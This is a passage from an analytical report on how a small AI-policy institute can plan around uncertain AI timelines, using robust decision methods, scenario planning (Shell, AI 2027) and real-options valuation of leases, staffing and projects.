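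Bloom also outlined how plans could change over the decades. On one path, managers would find an extra 2.1 million acre-feet of water a year by 2030, through new supply or lower demand. If the river then seemed to be in severe decline, they would raise the figure to more than 3.6 million in the following decade. He expected such signs to prompt a formal review, with people making the final decision.

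These comparisons were made in a model, and the river itself has done badly. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) judged that the rules in force since 2007, which predate the Basin Study, had not been robust enough. To prepare new rules, the Bureau's analysts again tested alternatives against many futures. They used RiverWare's software to run each alternative through 400 sequences of river flow (RiverWare, 2026). The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that they looked at how widely each alternative met its goals and which flows would probably make it fail.

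The Bureau had intended the new rules to last about 20 years, but after four years of talks the states still had no long-term agreement. The Bureau settled on a ten-year framework, under which officials expect to write new operating rules every two years. If they project that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000, they must consult on further action. When the Interior Department (2026) adopted the framework in August, the two reservoirs together held the least water since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

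The case suggests that the method can expose a plan's weaknesses before they do damage, and in simulations triggers reduce the harm from being wrong. But the method can't make people agree on who should bear a loss. The Bureau also found that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might fail to stabilise the reservoirs. An institute has an easier task in one respect, because a single board controls all of its commitments. It can also copy the two-year rules, which are a sensible response to disagreement, by keeping its long-term aims and making its binding commitments short.

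### Uses in AI policy

Writers on AI policy have mostly adopted the principles of robust planning without the simulations. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should try to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options as possible for afterwards. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the means to act early, expand their response and adjust it as conditions change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public bodies can't base their rules on one forecast of progress to 2030.

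RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* goes further and sorts policies by how much they depend on timelines. It counts technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination as worth having on any timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI comes soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it comes late. This sorting rests on the researchers' judgement, without support from simulations. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers directed and checked.

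It also leaves open how much to spend. As the RAND researchers point out, people can defend almost any precaution by arguing that too little preparation is worse than too much. An institute could agree that tracking AI progress is useful on every timeline and still have better uses for its next $250,000.

The same work suggests basing each kind of action on the evidence relevant to it. Safety measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies deploy those systems. Help for displaced workers can respond to observed effects on employment, provided governments have built the programmes beforehand. The institute's team testing dangerous abilities and its team studying the labour market should therefore watch different signs, although they share a budget.

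### Three triggers for the institute

The RAND researchers propose two signs that should make people reconsider longer timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them.

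An institute can get round part of this problem because it decides on its own staff and contracts. Its board can attach a default action to each trigger and require a vote to stop it. Trustees keep their judgement, but doing nothing no longer counts as keeping to the plan. Under the mixed plan, the board might adopt these three triggers and check them every quarter:

| Sign | Trigger | Default action |
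|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | An outside evaluator reports that AI does more than half of the research work at a leading company | Within 30 days, stop recruiting for long-term work and move half the staff doing it to tasks that can finish within six months |
| Pace of AI progress | For four quarters in a row, the Epoch Capabilities Index for public models rises no faster than it did from March 2024 to October 2025 | Turn the two-year contracts of staff building long-term capacity into permanent posts |
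| Limits on AI development | The United States and China have both enforced a binding cap on training compute for six months, and it has at least two more years to run | Commit the remaining funds for the four-year project |

These thresholds are illustrative, and a real board would adjust them to its own work. The board should include signs of delay as well as acceleration, because if it watches only for acceleration, it will keep moving people to urgent work and never find a reason to move them back.

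Each trigger also needs an exact statistic and an agreed source. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis. Trustees could therefore have disagreed about whether a trigger described only as "progress has doubled" had been met, depending on which figure they preferred.

### When a trigger comes too late

By the time a sign is public, the institute may have little time left to respond. Outsiders learned the size of Anthropic's acceleration only about a year after it began. Suppose that another acceleration starts in January 2027, becomes public in January 2028 and leads to transformative AI at the end of that year. If the institute takes up to three months to notice it through the quarterly review and another month to move staff, it has about eight months left. It can complete a six-month task, but not an 18-month one, which it would have had to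 start by mid-2027.

The institute therefore has to run the urgent half of the mixed plan from the start, and can expand it when the trigger is met. An institute that did only long-term work and relied on a trigger to switch would probably score much closer to 1 than to 7 in the early world. The RAND researchers similarly expect that many of their recommended preparations won't be ready if the shortest forecasts are correct, and advise starting immediately with whatever people can complete quickly.

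Planners can be slow to learn which future they face, even when the signs arrive on time. Bloom modelled a planner who in 2012 gives a 25% chance to a severe decline in the Colorado River's flow and a 50% chance to a milder one. In his example, the severe decline happens. By 2040 she has ruled out the futures without a decline, but she still isn't certain that the decline is the severe one. AI forecasters may get clearer evidence than river flows provide, or all their evidence may arrive within a single month.

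A more sensitive trigger gives more warning but produces more false alarms. If moving staff and moving them back costs the institute $300,000 (an invented figure), two false alarms cost $600,000, or 12% of a year's budget. The board can accept more false alarms when the default action is easy to reverse. It needs much weaker evidence to pause recruitment for three months than to cancel the four-year project.

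### Which plans belong in the comparison?

Regret measures each plan against the best alternative, so a new alternative can change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose a trustee proposes that all 20 staff campaign for a pause. This plan scores 20 in the early world and nothing in the other two. The best score in the early world is now 20 instead of 10, and the largest regrets become:

| Plan | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
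|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10 |
| Long | 9 | 19 |
| Mixed | 3 | 13 |
| Campaign | Not considered | 12 |

Minimax regret now selects the short plan. The board's choice has changed even though it rejected the campaign and learned nothing new about the other plans. This wouldn't happen with expected value, because adding a fourth plan doesn't change the scores of the first three.

The objection is a good reason not to let the rule decide automatically. If the campaign is feasible and would score 20, the board has learned that its existing plans achieve much less than is possible in the early world, and it should look for a version of the campaign that also works in the later worlds. If the institute has no campaigners and nobody would fund them, the plan doesn't belong in the table. Trustees can agree on what counts as feasible before they see any scores, which makes it harder to add a plan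 just to help a favourite. They can also check the result with satisficing. The mixed plan meets a standard of 5 in all three worlds, whatever other plans are on the list.

### What happens to evidence about probabilities?

Minimax regret wastes information about likelihood, because it selects the same plan whether the early world has a 1% or a 99% chance. If the early world were 90% likely, the short plan would have an expected score of 9.35 and the mixed plan 7.15. A board that still chose the mixed plan would give up almost a quarter of the expected value to protect itself against futures it thought unlikely.

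Counting the futures in which a plan passes can also bring in probabilities unnoticed, because it gives equal weight to every future in the chosen range and none to those outside it. With one future for the start of each year from 2029 to 2045, 17 in all, and the scores and standard used above, the long plan passes in 14 and the short plan in five. If the analysts stop at 2033, the short plan passes in all five futures and the long plan in two.

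Lempert (2025) defends the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, arguing that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems such as climate change. That can happen with AI timelines too, as when a board spends months arguing over a median that doesn't affect its choice. But this is an argument for bringing in probabilities late and as ranges, as analysts do in many robust decision studies. They take a set of plausible probability distributions and look for a plan with a good expected score under most of them.

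If the institute's trustees all put the probability of the early world between 20% and 50%, and split the remainder equally, the mixed plan is best or joint best for all of them, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If one trustee says 70%, they have a real disagreement about how likely the early world is, and it affects which plan to choose. A trustee who accepts the top of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that beats top experts, and expects no deliberate slowdown, has a good case for the short plan.

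### Can a small institute afford it?

The Colorado study drew on a federal agency, seven states and a detailed model of the river. An institute with 20 staff lacks those resources, but it can compare three plans with far fewer than the study's 23,508 futures. A spreadsheet with 20 or 30 would show most of what matters, and a few trustees could fill in the scores in an afternoon. Larger tests can often run on an ordinary laptop, and free software such as the EMA Workbench can generate the futures and search for those in which a plan fails. The Bureau of Reclamation ran a trial before using the method for the full study.

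AI may also reduce the work of building the model. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) applies generative AI to model building in environmental planning. A language model could write the code for an institute's simulation, but someone would still have to check the assumptions.

Lack of knowledge is a harder limit than lack of money. Water managers can check a river model against decades of measured flows, but no comparable record links a year of policy research to a safer transition to advanced AI. A simulation with thousands of runs would therefore mostly repeat the staff's guesses with unwarranted precision. For an institute of this size, a small table is better, with a low and a high estimate in each cell and the reasons beside them. Two trustees can fill it in separately before they meet. They should first discuss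 any cell where their estimates differ by more than 3 points, because a difference that large is at least as big as the mixed plan's worst regret.

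## Scenario planning: what exercises and experiments show

A trustee who scores a plan 7 out of 10 in the early world needs some idea of what the institute would be doing there. Scenario planning can supply that detail. It needs no computer and usually covers only three or four futures, while a robust decision study covers thousands.

### How an exercise runs

Participants first list the forces that will shape their work and separate what is already settled from what could go either way. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, called the settled part "predetermined elements". His example in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which can be expected to reach the cities downstream within days. For the example institute, the predetermined elements include the US presidential election of November 2028 and the years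 it takes to train a researcher. The uncertainties include when transformative AI will arrive and whether governments will limit AI development.

The group then picks the uncertainties that matter most to its plans. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures. In Shell's first trial in France, the planners combined plentiful or scarce natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil market. They found that combining obvious uncertainties didn't help managers make decisions. The later scenarios were more useful because the planners had worked out what each oil-producing country would want to do, and why. An institute will likewise learn little from "AI comes early" and "AI comes late" until it works out how AI companies, officials and funders would behave in each.

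Next, participants test their plans. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple way to do this, used in workshops for American transport planners. Each expert worked in one scenario, divided 100 points among the proposed investments by how useful each would be there, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The groups then met to look for investments useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. Trustees could do the same with the six posts, the project, the lease and the reserve. Last, the group lists early signs that one scenario is coming true, which can trigger a change of plan.

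Paul Schoemaker's version, in *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review), follows much the same order, identifying basic trends and uncertainties before building scenarios. He recommended it as a cure for overconfidence and tunnel vision, and researchers have since tested that claim.

### What happened at Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that covered the next six years and assumed existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that oil would soon become scarce enough for producers to dictate terms. In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios to top management. Three had a supply disruption around 1975, when the oil-producing countries were due to renegotiate prices. The other three showed how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. One of these required three highly unlikely conditions: huge discoveries in every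 region at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no wars or accidents.

Managers liked the presentation, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. The shock came in autumn 1973, well before the date in the scenarios. Wack credits Shell with being ready for the crisis but not for its timing, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. Wack was describing his own method 12 years after the crisis, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without it. The case also offers only limited encouragement for planning around AI timelines, because timing is most of the institute's problem.

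Shell's planners did have one technique for timing. In 1973 they added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by five and 15 years, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. They chose five years because that was typically how long a new oil facility took to bring into service, and 15 because that was how long it took to pay off. An institute can likewise base the delays it tests on its commitments instead of a forecast. A board preparing for transformative AI in 2028 could ask what it would regret if AI came four years later, by which time the institute could have finished the four-year project, or ten years later, by which time the long plan would have matured.

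### Do scenarios improve people's judgement?

Most published evidence for scenario planning consists of success stories like Shell's, which *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls extremely weak scientifically. Experiments are more informative, though many used students as participants.

Several experiments measured overconfidence, the tendency to give too narrow a range when estimating a future number. Phadnis and colleagues summarise two early experiments with opposite results. In Schoemaker's, which had no control group, MBA students widened their ranges after using scenarios. In Kuhn and Sniezek's, psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group did. Schoemaker also found that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges, because they didn't believe their own reasons.

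A later randomised experiment is more discouraging. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of weekly sales for six products and asked them to forecast the next week's sales. Two of the three groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. Sales varied randomly around a constant average of 125 units. Students without scenarios missed this figure by 17 units on average, and those with scenarios by 23 or 24. Nearly all the students underestimated how much sales varied, whether or not they had read scenarios.

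The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales and discounted the other. Trustees who read a fast and a slow AI scenario just after November's news could easily do the same. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers had built the sales figures without any trend, so reacting to the latest figure was always a mistake, whereas AI progress may really have accelerated.

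Scenarios have done more to change what people choose:

- Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Those who worked with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often than those who worked with forecasts, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.
- Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found in an experiment with 252 graduate management students that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved the quality of decisions, but the students rated that quality themselves.
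- Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who first imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to switch, but the exercise helped less if they had done very well with the old strategy.

The transport workshops, whose participants were experienced professionals, had similar results. In the workshop that measured confidence most finely, the experts' average barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. In another, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. After working through several scenarios, they chose the least flexible option 50% of the time, down from 65%, and the two most flexible options 34% of the time, up from 20%. The workshops had no control group, and the statistical test of the investment choices treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent,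 which makes the result look more certain than it is.

An institute probably shouldn't expect a scenario exercise to improve its forecasts. The exercise is more likely to lead trustees to ask for a break clause. That flexibility costs money, and the experiments don't show whether it is worth paying for, because none of them followed a real organisation to see if its choices turned out well.

### Do firms that plan ahead do better?

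*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) surveyed 83 large European firms in 2008 and compared their answers with their financial results seven years later. Each firm received two scores: one for how much it needed foresight, based on how complex and changeable its business was, and one for how well developed its foresight practices were. Firms whose two scores matched had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% overall, and their market value grew by 75%, compared with 25% overall.

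These are big differences, but firms that plan may differ from other firms in ways that also raise profits, such as better managers, more patient owners or larger research budgets. Rohrbeck and Kum did not control for these factors and recommend that larger studies do so. They did check whether successful firms had more money for foresight, and found that the best performers in 2008 were less well prepared than the worst, which counts against that explanation. It also means that many well-prepared firms were performing poorly in 2008 and had more room to improve, although this alone wouldn't carry them above the average.

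The sample was also small, with profit figures for 70 firms and market values for only 42. Rohrbeck and Kum counted any gap above 15 percentage points as significant instead of using a standard statistical test. "Foresight" covered technology scouts and units that invest in start-ups as well as scenarios, so the study can't isolate the effect of scenario planning. Firms with more foresight than they needed lost 6% of their market value on average, which may be the study's most useful result for a small institute. Only about 13 of the 83 firms were in that group, but a 20-person organisation still has little reason to set up a foresight department.

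Other field evidence is weaker. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use it. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that 97% of multinationals in a survey agreed that foresight helps them learn, but this is opinion rather than a measured result. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares one successful exercise with one that failed, and suggests interviewing participants beforehand to find out whether they are ready to question their strategy. Two cases can't prove much, but a director could hold these interviews in a day.

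### What the AI scenarios were for

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as its best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, and made it concrete enough for others to check. The team drew partly on wargames (tabletop exercises), in which players take the roles of presidents or company heads and respond to each other's moves. A game can bring up a move that a lone author would miss, though it can't show how likely the move is. An institute could run one in half a day, with one trustee playing its largest funder and cancelling a grant, to find out who has the authority to reassign staff at short notice.

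Unlike the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, which is why it is subtitled *Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader objected that it never considers the US government taking over the AI companies. Someone playing the president in a tabletop exercise might well have tried that.

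Shell's method requires a set of contrasting futures, which neither work provides. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has written such a set, *The future of AI*, to help officials test policies. Its five scenarios range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The centre revised them with outside experts and consulted the *AI 2027* team, among others. Earlier, in 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for policymakers, set in 2030.

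There is little public evidence that any of these scenarios led an organisation to change its hiring, projects or property. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US vice president JD Vance, but that doesn't show that anyone changed a budget. Even at Shell, where the planners worked inside the company and presented to managers in person, most decision centres carried on as before.

### When one story becomes the forecast

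A detailed story can make its date seem more certain than its authors think it is. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both later than 2027. The year was still a defensible choice, because a story needs a date and 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year. The authors also said they were highly uncertain. They wanted to work through events step by step rather than rely on abstractions, and the dated predictions later let Lifland and Kokotajlo measure how far progress lagged behind the scenario.

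Ord objects that most people hear a named year as a forecast, whatever the authors meant by it. He also shows that a single date represents Kokotajlo's view poorly. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave AI as good as top experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By these estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

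Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, even though it makes the scenario less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of happening. Psychologists call the error of judging a more detailed story to be more likely the conjunction fallacy.

The transport workshops offer some evidence that a single scenario also influences experts. In one workshop, each expert spent the morning in a single scenario. For investments that suited that scenario, 63% of the experts' changes of mind were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% across all investments. The result is partly circular, because the experts' own votes helped decide which investments suited the scenario. The experts had also just spent hours discussing the same future with colleagues, so part of the effect may come from the group.

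The reasons for dating the story in *AI 2027* and Ord's worry about doing so can both be right. The practical mistake is to plan with only one story. *AI 2027* has two endings, but both follow the same early timeline, so they don't help an institute choose the length of a lease. *Plan A* has a later date for superintelligence, but only because governments intervene. An institute that also wants to prepare for slow technical progress needs something like the AI winter scenario.

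The year in *Plan A*'s title could also mislead a board, because transformative AI arrives years before 2040 in the scenario. The world economy grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the middle of that decade. For the institute's purposes, *Plan A* is therefore closer to the middle world than the late one.

Reading two scenarios may not be enough, since the students in Goodwin and colleagues' study had two and apparently discounted one. The institute could ask trustees to write down their probabilities before reading anything, then assign half the trustees to each scenario and ask them to defend the best plan for it. Nobody has tested whether this prevents anchoring on AI dates, but it would at least let the institute see any change of mind.

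### The four-year project in two futures

If the trustees think the early, middle and late worlds are equally likely, their median date for transformative AI is 2033. The four-year project would end in December 2030, two years before that, so a board that looked only at the median would probably approve it without changes. Working through the early and late worlds raises questions that such a board would miss.

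| Question | Early world (by the end of 2028) | Late world (2045) |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the project is complete when transformative AI arrives? | Half at best | All of it, 14 years earlier |
| Who needs the findings? | Officials in the present US administration | Officials who take office up to four presidential elections after the project ends |
| What would the institute regret? | Saving every result for the final report | Studying only the AI models and companies of 2027 |
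| What would be an early sign? | AI does more than half of the research at a leading company | A year of progress no faster than before October 2025 |

In the early world, the institute has spent $2 million by the end of 2028 and published nothing usable. In the late world it has published everything, but much of it describes systems that disappeared long ago. The people it trained and any methods that work on newer systems are more likely to last. The trustees could therefore ask the project team for a usable result by mid-2028 and for methods that other researchers can apply to later models. They can agree on both changes even if they disagree about AI timelines.

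If an early result took two months of the team's time, it would cost about $167,000. With a one-in-three chance of the early world, the original design's expected waste is about $667,000, a third of the $2 million. The early result would pay for itself if it cut that expected waste by a quarter.

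## Real options: what it is worth to be able to stop, grow or wait

Trustees who want a break clause after a scenario exercise still have to decide how much to pay for it. They can use real-options analysis to set a maximum price. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to expand, delay, change or abandon a commitment later. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. The holder can profit if the share rises above that price, and loses only what the option cost if it falls. A real option applies the same idea to an office, a post or a project.

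Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, sorts the options that come with business investments into types. Four of them matter most to the example institute:

| Option | What the holder can do | At the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Put off a decision while learning more | Stay in the present office for a year before signing a five-year lease |
| Abandon | Stop, and save whatever is still to pay | End the four-year project after its first year |
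| Expand | Add to something that has gone well | Take the floor above at a rent agreed in advance |
| Switch | Use the same people or equipment for other work | Move someone who tests AI models to advising officials |

An option to expand can justify a project that is worth less than it costs on its own. Suppose a pilot course for new researchers costs $300,000 and is worth only $200,000 in itself, but running it lets the institute later spend $1 million on a full programme, which is worth $2 million if there is time for one. If the chance of having time is one in three, the option to expand is worth about $333,000, and the pilot has a net value of about $233,000. If the chance is below one in ten, the pilot is not worth its cost.

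### How economists came to value waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an early version of the idea in 1974, for decisions about wild land. Developing the land is irreversible, while preserving it leaves the choice open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods, in which the owner learns the land's future value at the start of the second. If A and B are the later values of developing and preserving, the gain from being able to learn first is

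E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E means the expected value. Suppose that a forest will turn out to be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and that the same land would be worth 4 as farmland. An owner who must choose for good today preserves the forest, for an expected value of 5. An owner who learns first preserves it only if it is worth 10 and otherwise farms it, for an expected value of 7. The difference of 2 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It can't be negative, because an owner is free to ignore what they learn. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply used the average.

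McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied when a firm should invest in a project whose value keeps changing if it can't recover the investment. They found that under quite ordinary assumptions the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost, whereas the usual rule is to invest as soon as the benefits exceed the cost. Waiting lets the firm see whether the project becomes a bad one before it commits.

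Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, organised this research around the analogy with financial options. Their central point is that committing now gives up the option to wait, and the value of that option should be counted as a cost alongside rent and salaries. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows how to calculate it with the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the right to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the value of the information gained by waiting.

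### A lease with a break clause

The institute's fixed lease costs $600,000 a year for five years, or $3.0 million. Suppose the landlord also offers a lease at $660,000 a year that the institute can end after two years. If it stays for all five, it pays $3.3 million, which is $300,000 more than under the fixed lease. If it leaves after two, it pays $1.32 million. If the chance that it will still need the space after year two is p, the flexible lease has an expected cost of $1.32 million plus p times $1.98 million. This is less than the fixed lease costs when p is below about 85%.

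| Chance of still needing the space | Expected cost with a break | Saving over the fixed lease | Highest yearly rent worth paying for the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.11 million | $888,000 | $938,000 |
| 60% | $2.51 million | $492,000 | $789,000 |
| 85% | $3.00 million | About nothing | $659,000 |
| 95% | $3.20 million | −$201,000 | $619,000 |

These figures ignore interest, but at 4% the break-even chance would move by less than one percentage point.

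The last column is the most useful in a negotiation. A board that thinks there is a 60% chance it will need the space could pay almost a third more than the fixed rent and still break even.

The break clause also remains a good choice when forecasts change. Suppose the institute will need the office unless the early world arrives. If November's news raises the board's probability of that world from 20% to 50%, as in the earlier example, the clause's expected saving rises from $96,000 to $690,000, so the board would favour it both before and after the news.

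The break clause is worth less if the institute could sublet the office. Trigeorgis points out that options held together can be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values, and here subletting partly replaces the break. If the institute could let the empty office for half the rent, the saving at 60% would fall from $492,000 to $132,000. If a subtenant would pay more than about 68% of the rent, the fixed lease would be cheaper. The director should therefore ask a letting agent what the space would fetch before paying for a break. The agent's estimate may be too high, though, because a shock that empties this office could empty others nearby.

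### Starting the project, or waiting a year

The four-year project costs $1 million a year. Suppose that its results are worth $8 million if they are still useful at the end and nothing otherwise, that the chance of their being useful is 60%, and that the board will know which it is after one year. It then has three choices:

| Plan | Calculation in millions of dollars | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
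| Commit to all four years now | 0.6 × 8 − 4 | $0.8 million |
| Start now, with the right to stop after a year | 0.6 × (8 − 3) − 1 | $2.0 million |
| Wait a year, then start only if the results will be useful | 0.6 × (8 − 4) | $2.4 million |

The right to stop adds $1.2 million to the project's expected value, because the institute avoids spending $3 million in the 40% of cases where the project is no longer useful. It also makes a riskier project worth starting. A staged start breaks even if the project has a 20% chance of being useful, compared with 50% for full commitment. If stopping meant paying partners $500,000, the staged start would still be worth $1.8 million.

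Waiting looks better still in the table, but only because of two assumptions: that the board learns just as much without doing any work, and that the results are worth just as much a year later. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) uses two small examples about costs to show how much the first assumption matters.

In one example, a firm can learn how hard a project is only by starting it. The first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that the project will then need a second phase costing $4. The completed project is worth $2.80, less than the $3 it would cost on average to finish. But a firm that pays for the first phase and abandons the project if it needs a second gains 40 cents on average. It should start right away, because waiting would bring no new information.

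In the other, the cost is $3 today and will be either $2 or $4 next year, whatever the firm does. The finished project is worth $3.20. The firm would gain 20 cents by investing now and an average of 60 cents by waiting and investing only if the cost falls, so it should wait.

An institute's projects usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. Trustees will learn about AI progress whether or not they start the project, but they have to ask for data to find out whether officials will share it with the research team. Suppose the 60% combines a 75% chance that the results will still be useful to the outside world and an 80% chance that the method works, and that only a year of work can reveal whether it does. Waiting a year and then making a staged start would then be worth $2.25 million, only $250,000 more than starting at once.

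### What a deadline does to the case for waiting

The second assumption, that delay costs nothing, is the weaker one for work on AI. With the simple 60% chance, waiting saves $1 million in the 40% of cases where the project proves useless, an expected saving of $400,000. In the other 60%, waiting loses money if the results are worth less a year later. Waiting breaks even when that loss is $667,000, or about 8% of the project's value. With the uncertainty divided as above, the break-even loss falls to about 5%.

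A year's delay can easily cut a project's value by 8% when transformative AI might arrive before the project finishes. If the project starts in January 2028 instead of January 2027, it finishes at the end of 2031 instead of the end of 2030. On the invented distribution in the first section, transformative AI has an 11% chance of arriving during that extra year if it hasn't arrived already. If the findings are worthless once it arrives, the delay cuts the project's value by 11%. Waiting until things are clearer, as is often advised, is then worth $1.86 million, slightly less than the $2.0 million for a staged start.

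McDonald and Siegel allowed for a similar danger. In their example, an innovator is waiting to launch a product when a rival brings out a better one, and the opportunity becomes worthless overnight. If the project's value otherwise has no upward or downward trend, the firm should invest once its value reaches b ÷ (b − 1) times its cost, where b is the positive solution of

b(b − 1) = 2(r + λ) ÷ σ²

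Here r is the interest rate, σ² is the variance of the yearly rate of change in the project's value, and λ is the yearly chance of a sudden fall to zero. The chance of a sudden fall therefore has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With r at 2% and σ² at 0.02, which McDonald and Siegel consider a reasonable value, the results are:

| Yearly chance that the opportunity disappears | b | Invest when the project is worth |
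|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2.00 times its cost |
| 4% | 3 | 1.50 times its cost |
| 10% | 4 | 1.33 times its cost |
| 18% | 5 | 1.25 times its cost |

A median forecast of seven years implies about a 10% chance each year that AI arrives. An institute with that forecast should still want a project's value to exceed its cost before committing irreversibly, but only by a third of the cost instead of the whole of it. The project's value in this formula must already allow for the chance that AI arrives after the work has begun.

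A positive "option value" does not by itself justify delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has held back, from the net value of holding back. The first can be positive when the second is negative. Suppose a year's delay cuts the project's value by 35%, to $5.2 million. Waiting to learn and then choosing is worth $720,000. If the board waited but learned nothing, it would drop the project on the average figures, so waiting would be worth nothing. The quasi-option value is the difference, $720,000. But full commitment today is worth $800,000, so waiting is worth $80,000 less than even the least flexible plan, and far less than a staged start.

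*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* concludes that a firm should invest only when what it would lose by waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. The institute would lose a lot by delaying a report that officials need before the next AI model, but little by delaying a five-year lease. The board could reasonably start the report in January and put off the lease for a year.

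### What firms do under uncertainty

Firms do tend to invest less when they are unsure about future sales. *Investment and Subjective Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2022) used a US Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 manufacturing plants. Managers gave a range of possible sales figures for the following year and a probability for each, which let the researchers measure each manager's uncertainty. A two-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty was associated with about 6% less investment. More uncertain plants also had slower growth in employment and sales, but they used more rented equipment and temporary workers.

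This is roughly what option theory would predict, and pessimism alone does not easily explain the move towards renting and temporary staff. But the evidence is a correlation, and a plant in trouble may have both an uncertain manager and less money to invest. The study also does not show that the cautious plants made better decisions, and none of their managers was planning around a date after which the product might be worthless.

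Folta and Foote argue in *Temporary Employees as Real Options* that firms pay a premium for temporary workers because they protect the firm against shocks and let it see how someone works before making a long-term offer. The argument is theoretical, but the second benefit should matter to an institute that recruits from a young field with few established credentials. *Human resources, temporary employment contracts and strategic use of real options* also models the temporary contract as a trial period, used to deal with uncertainty about an employee's ability.

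Few firms seem to do the calculations formally. Graham and Harvey's *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?* reports answers from 392 finance chiefs, about 9% of those they approached. More than a quarter said they always or almost always used real options, while three-quarters said the same of ordinary net present value. Graham and Harvey suspected that most of those who reported using real options meant a way of thinking about strategy rather than a method of valuation.

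A later survey with a narrower definition found much less use. In *The Use of Real Options Theory in Scandinavia's Largest Companies*, Horn, Kjærland and colleagues (2015) asked firms whether they used real options as an analytical tool, and 23 of 384 (6%) said yes. None of the 23 treated it as their main method. Comparable surveys had found 14.3% in the United States and 16.8% in Canada, among firms that were larger or spent more on research. Seven in ten of the Scandinavian finance chiefs did not know the method, so its low use is little evidence of whether it works. One of them read about it after receiving the questionnaire and decided it would suit the company very well.

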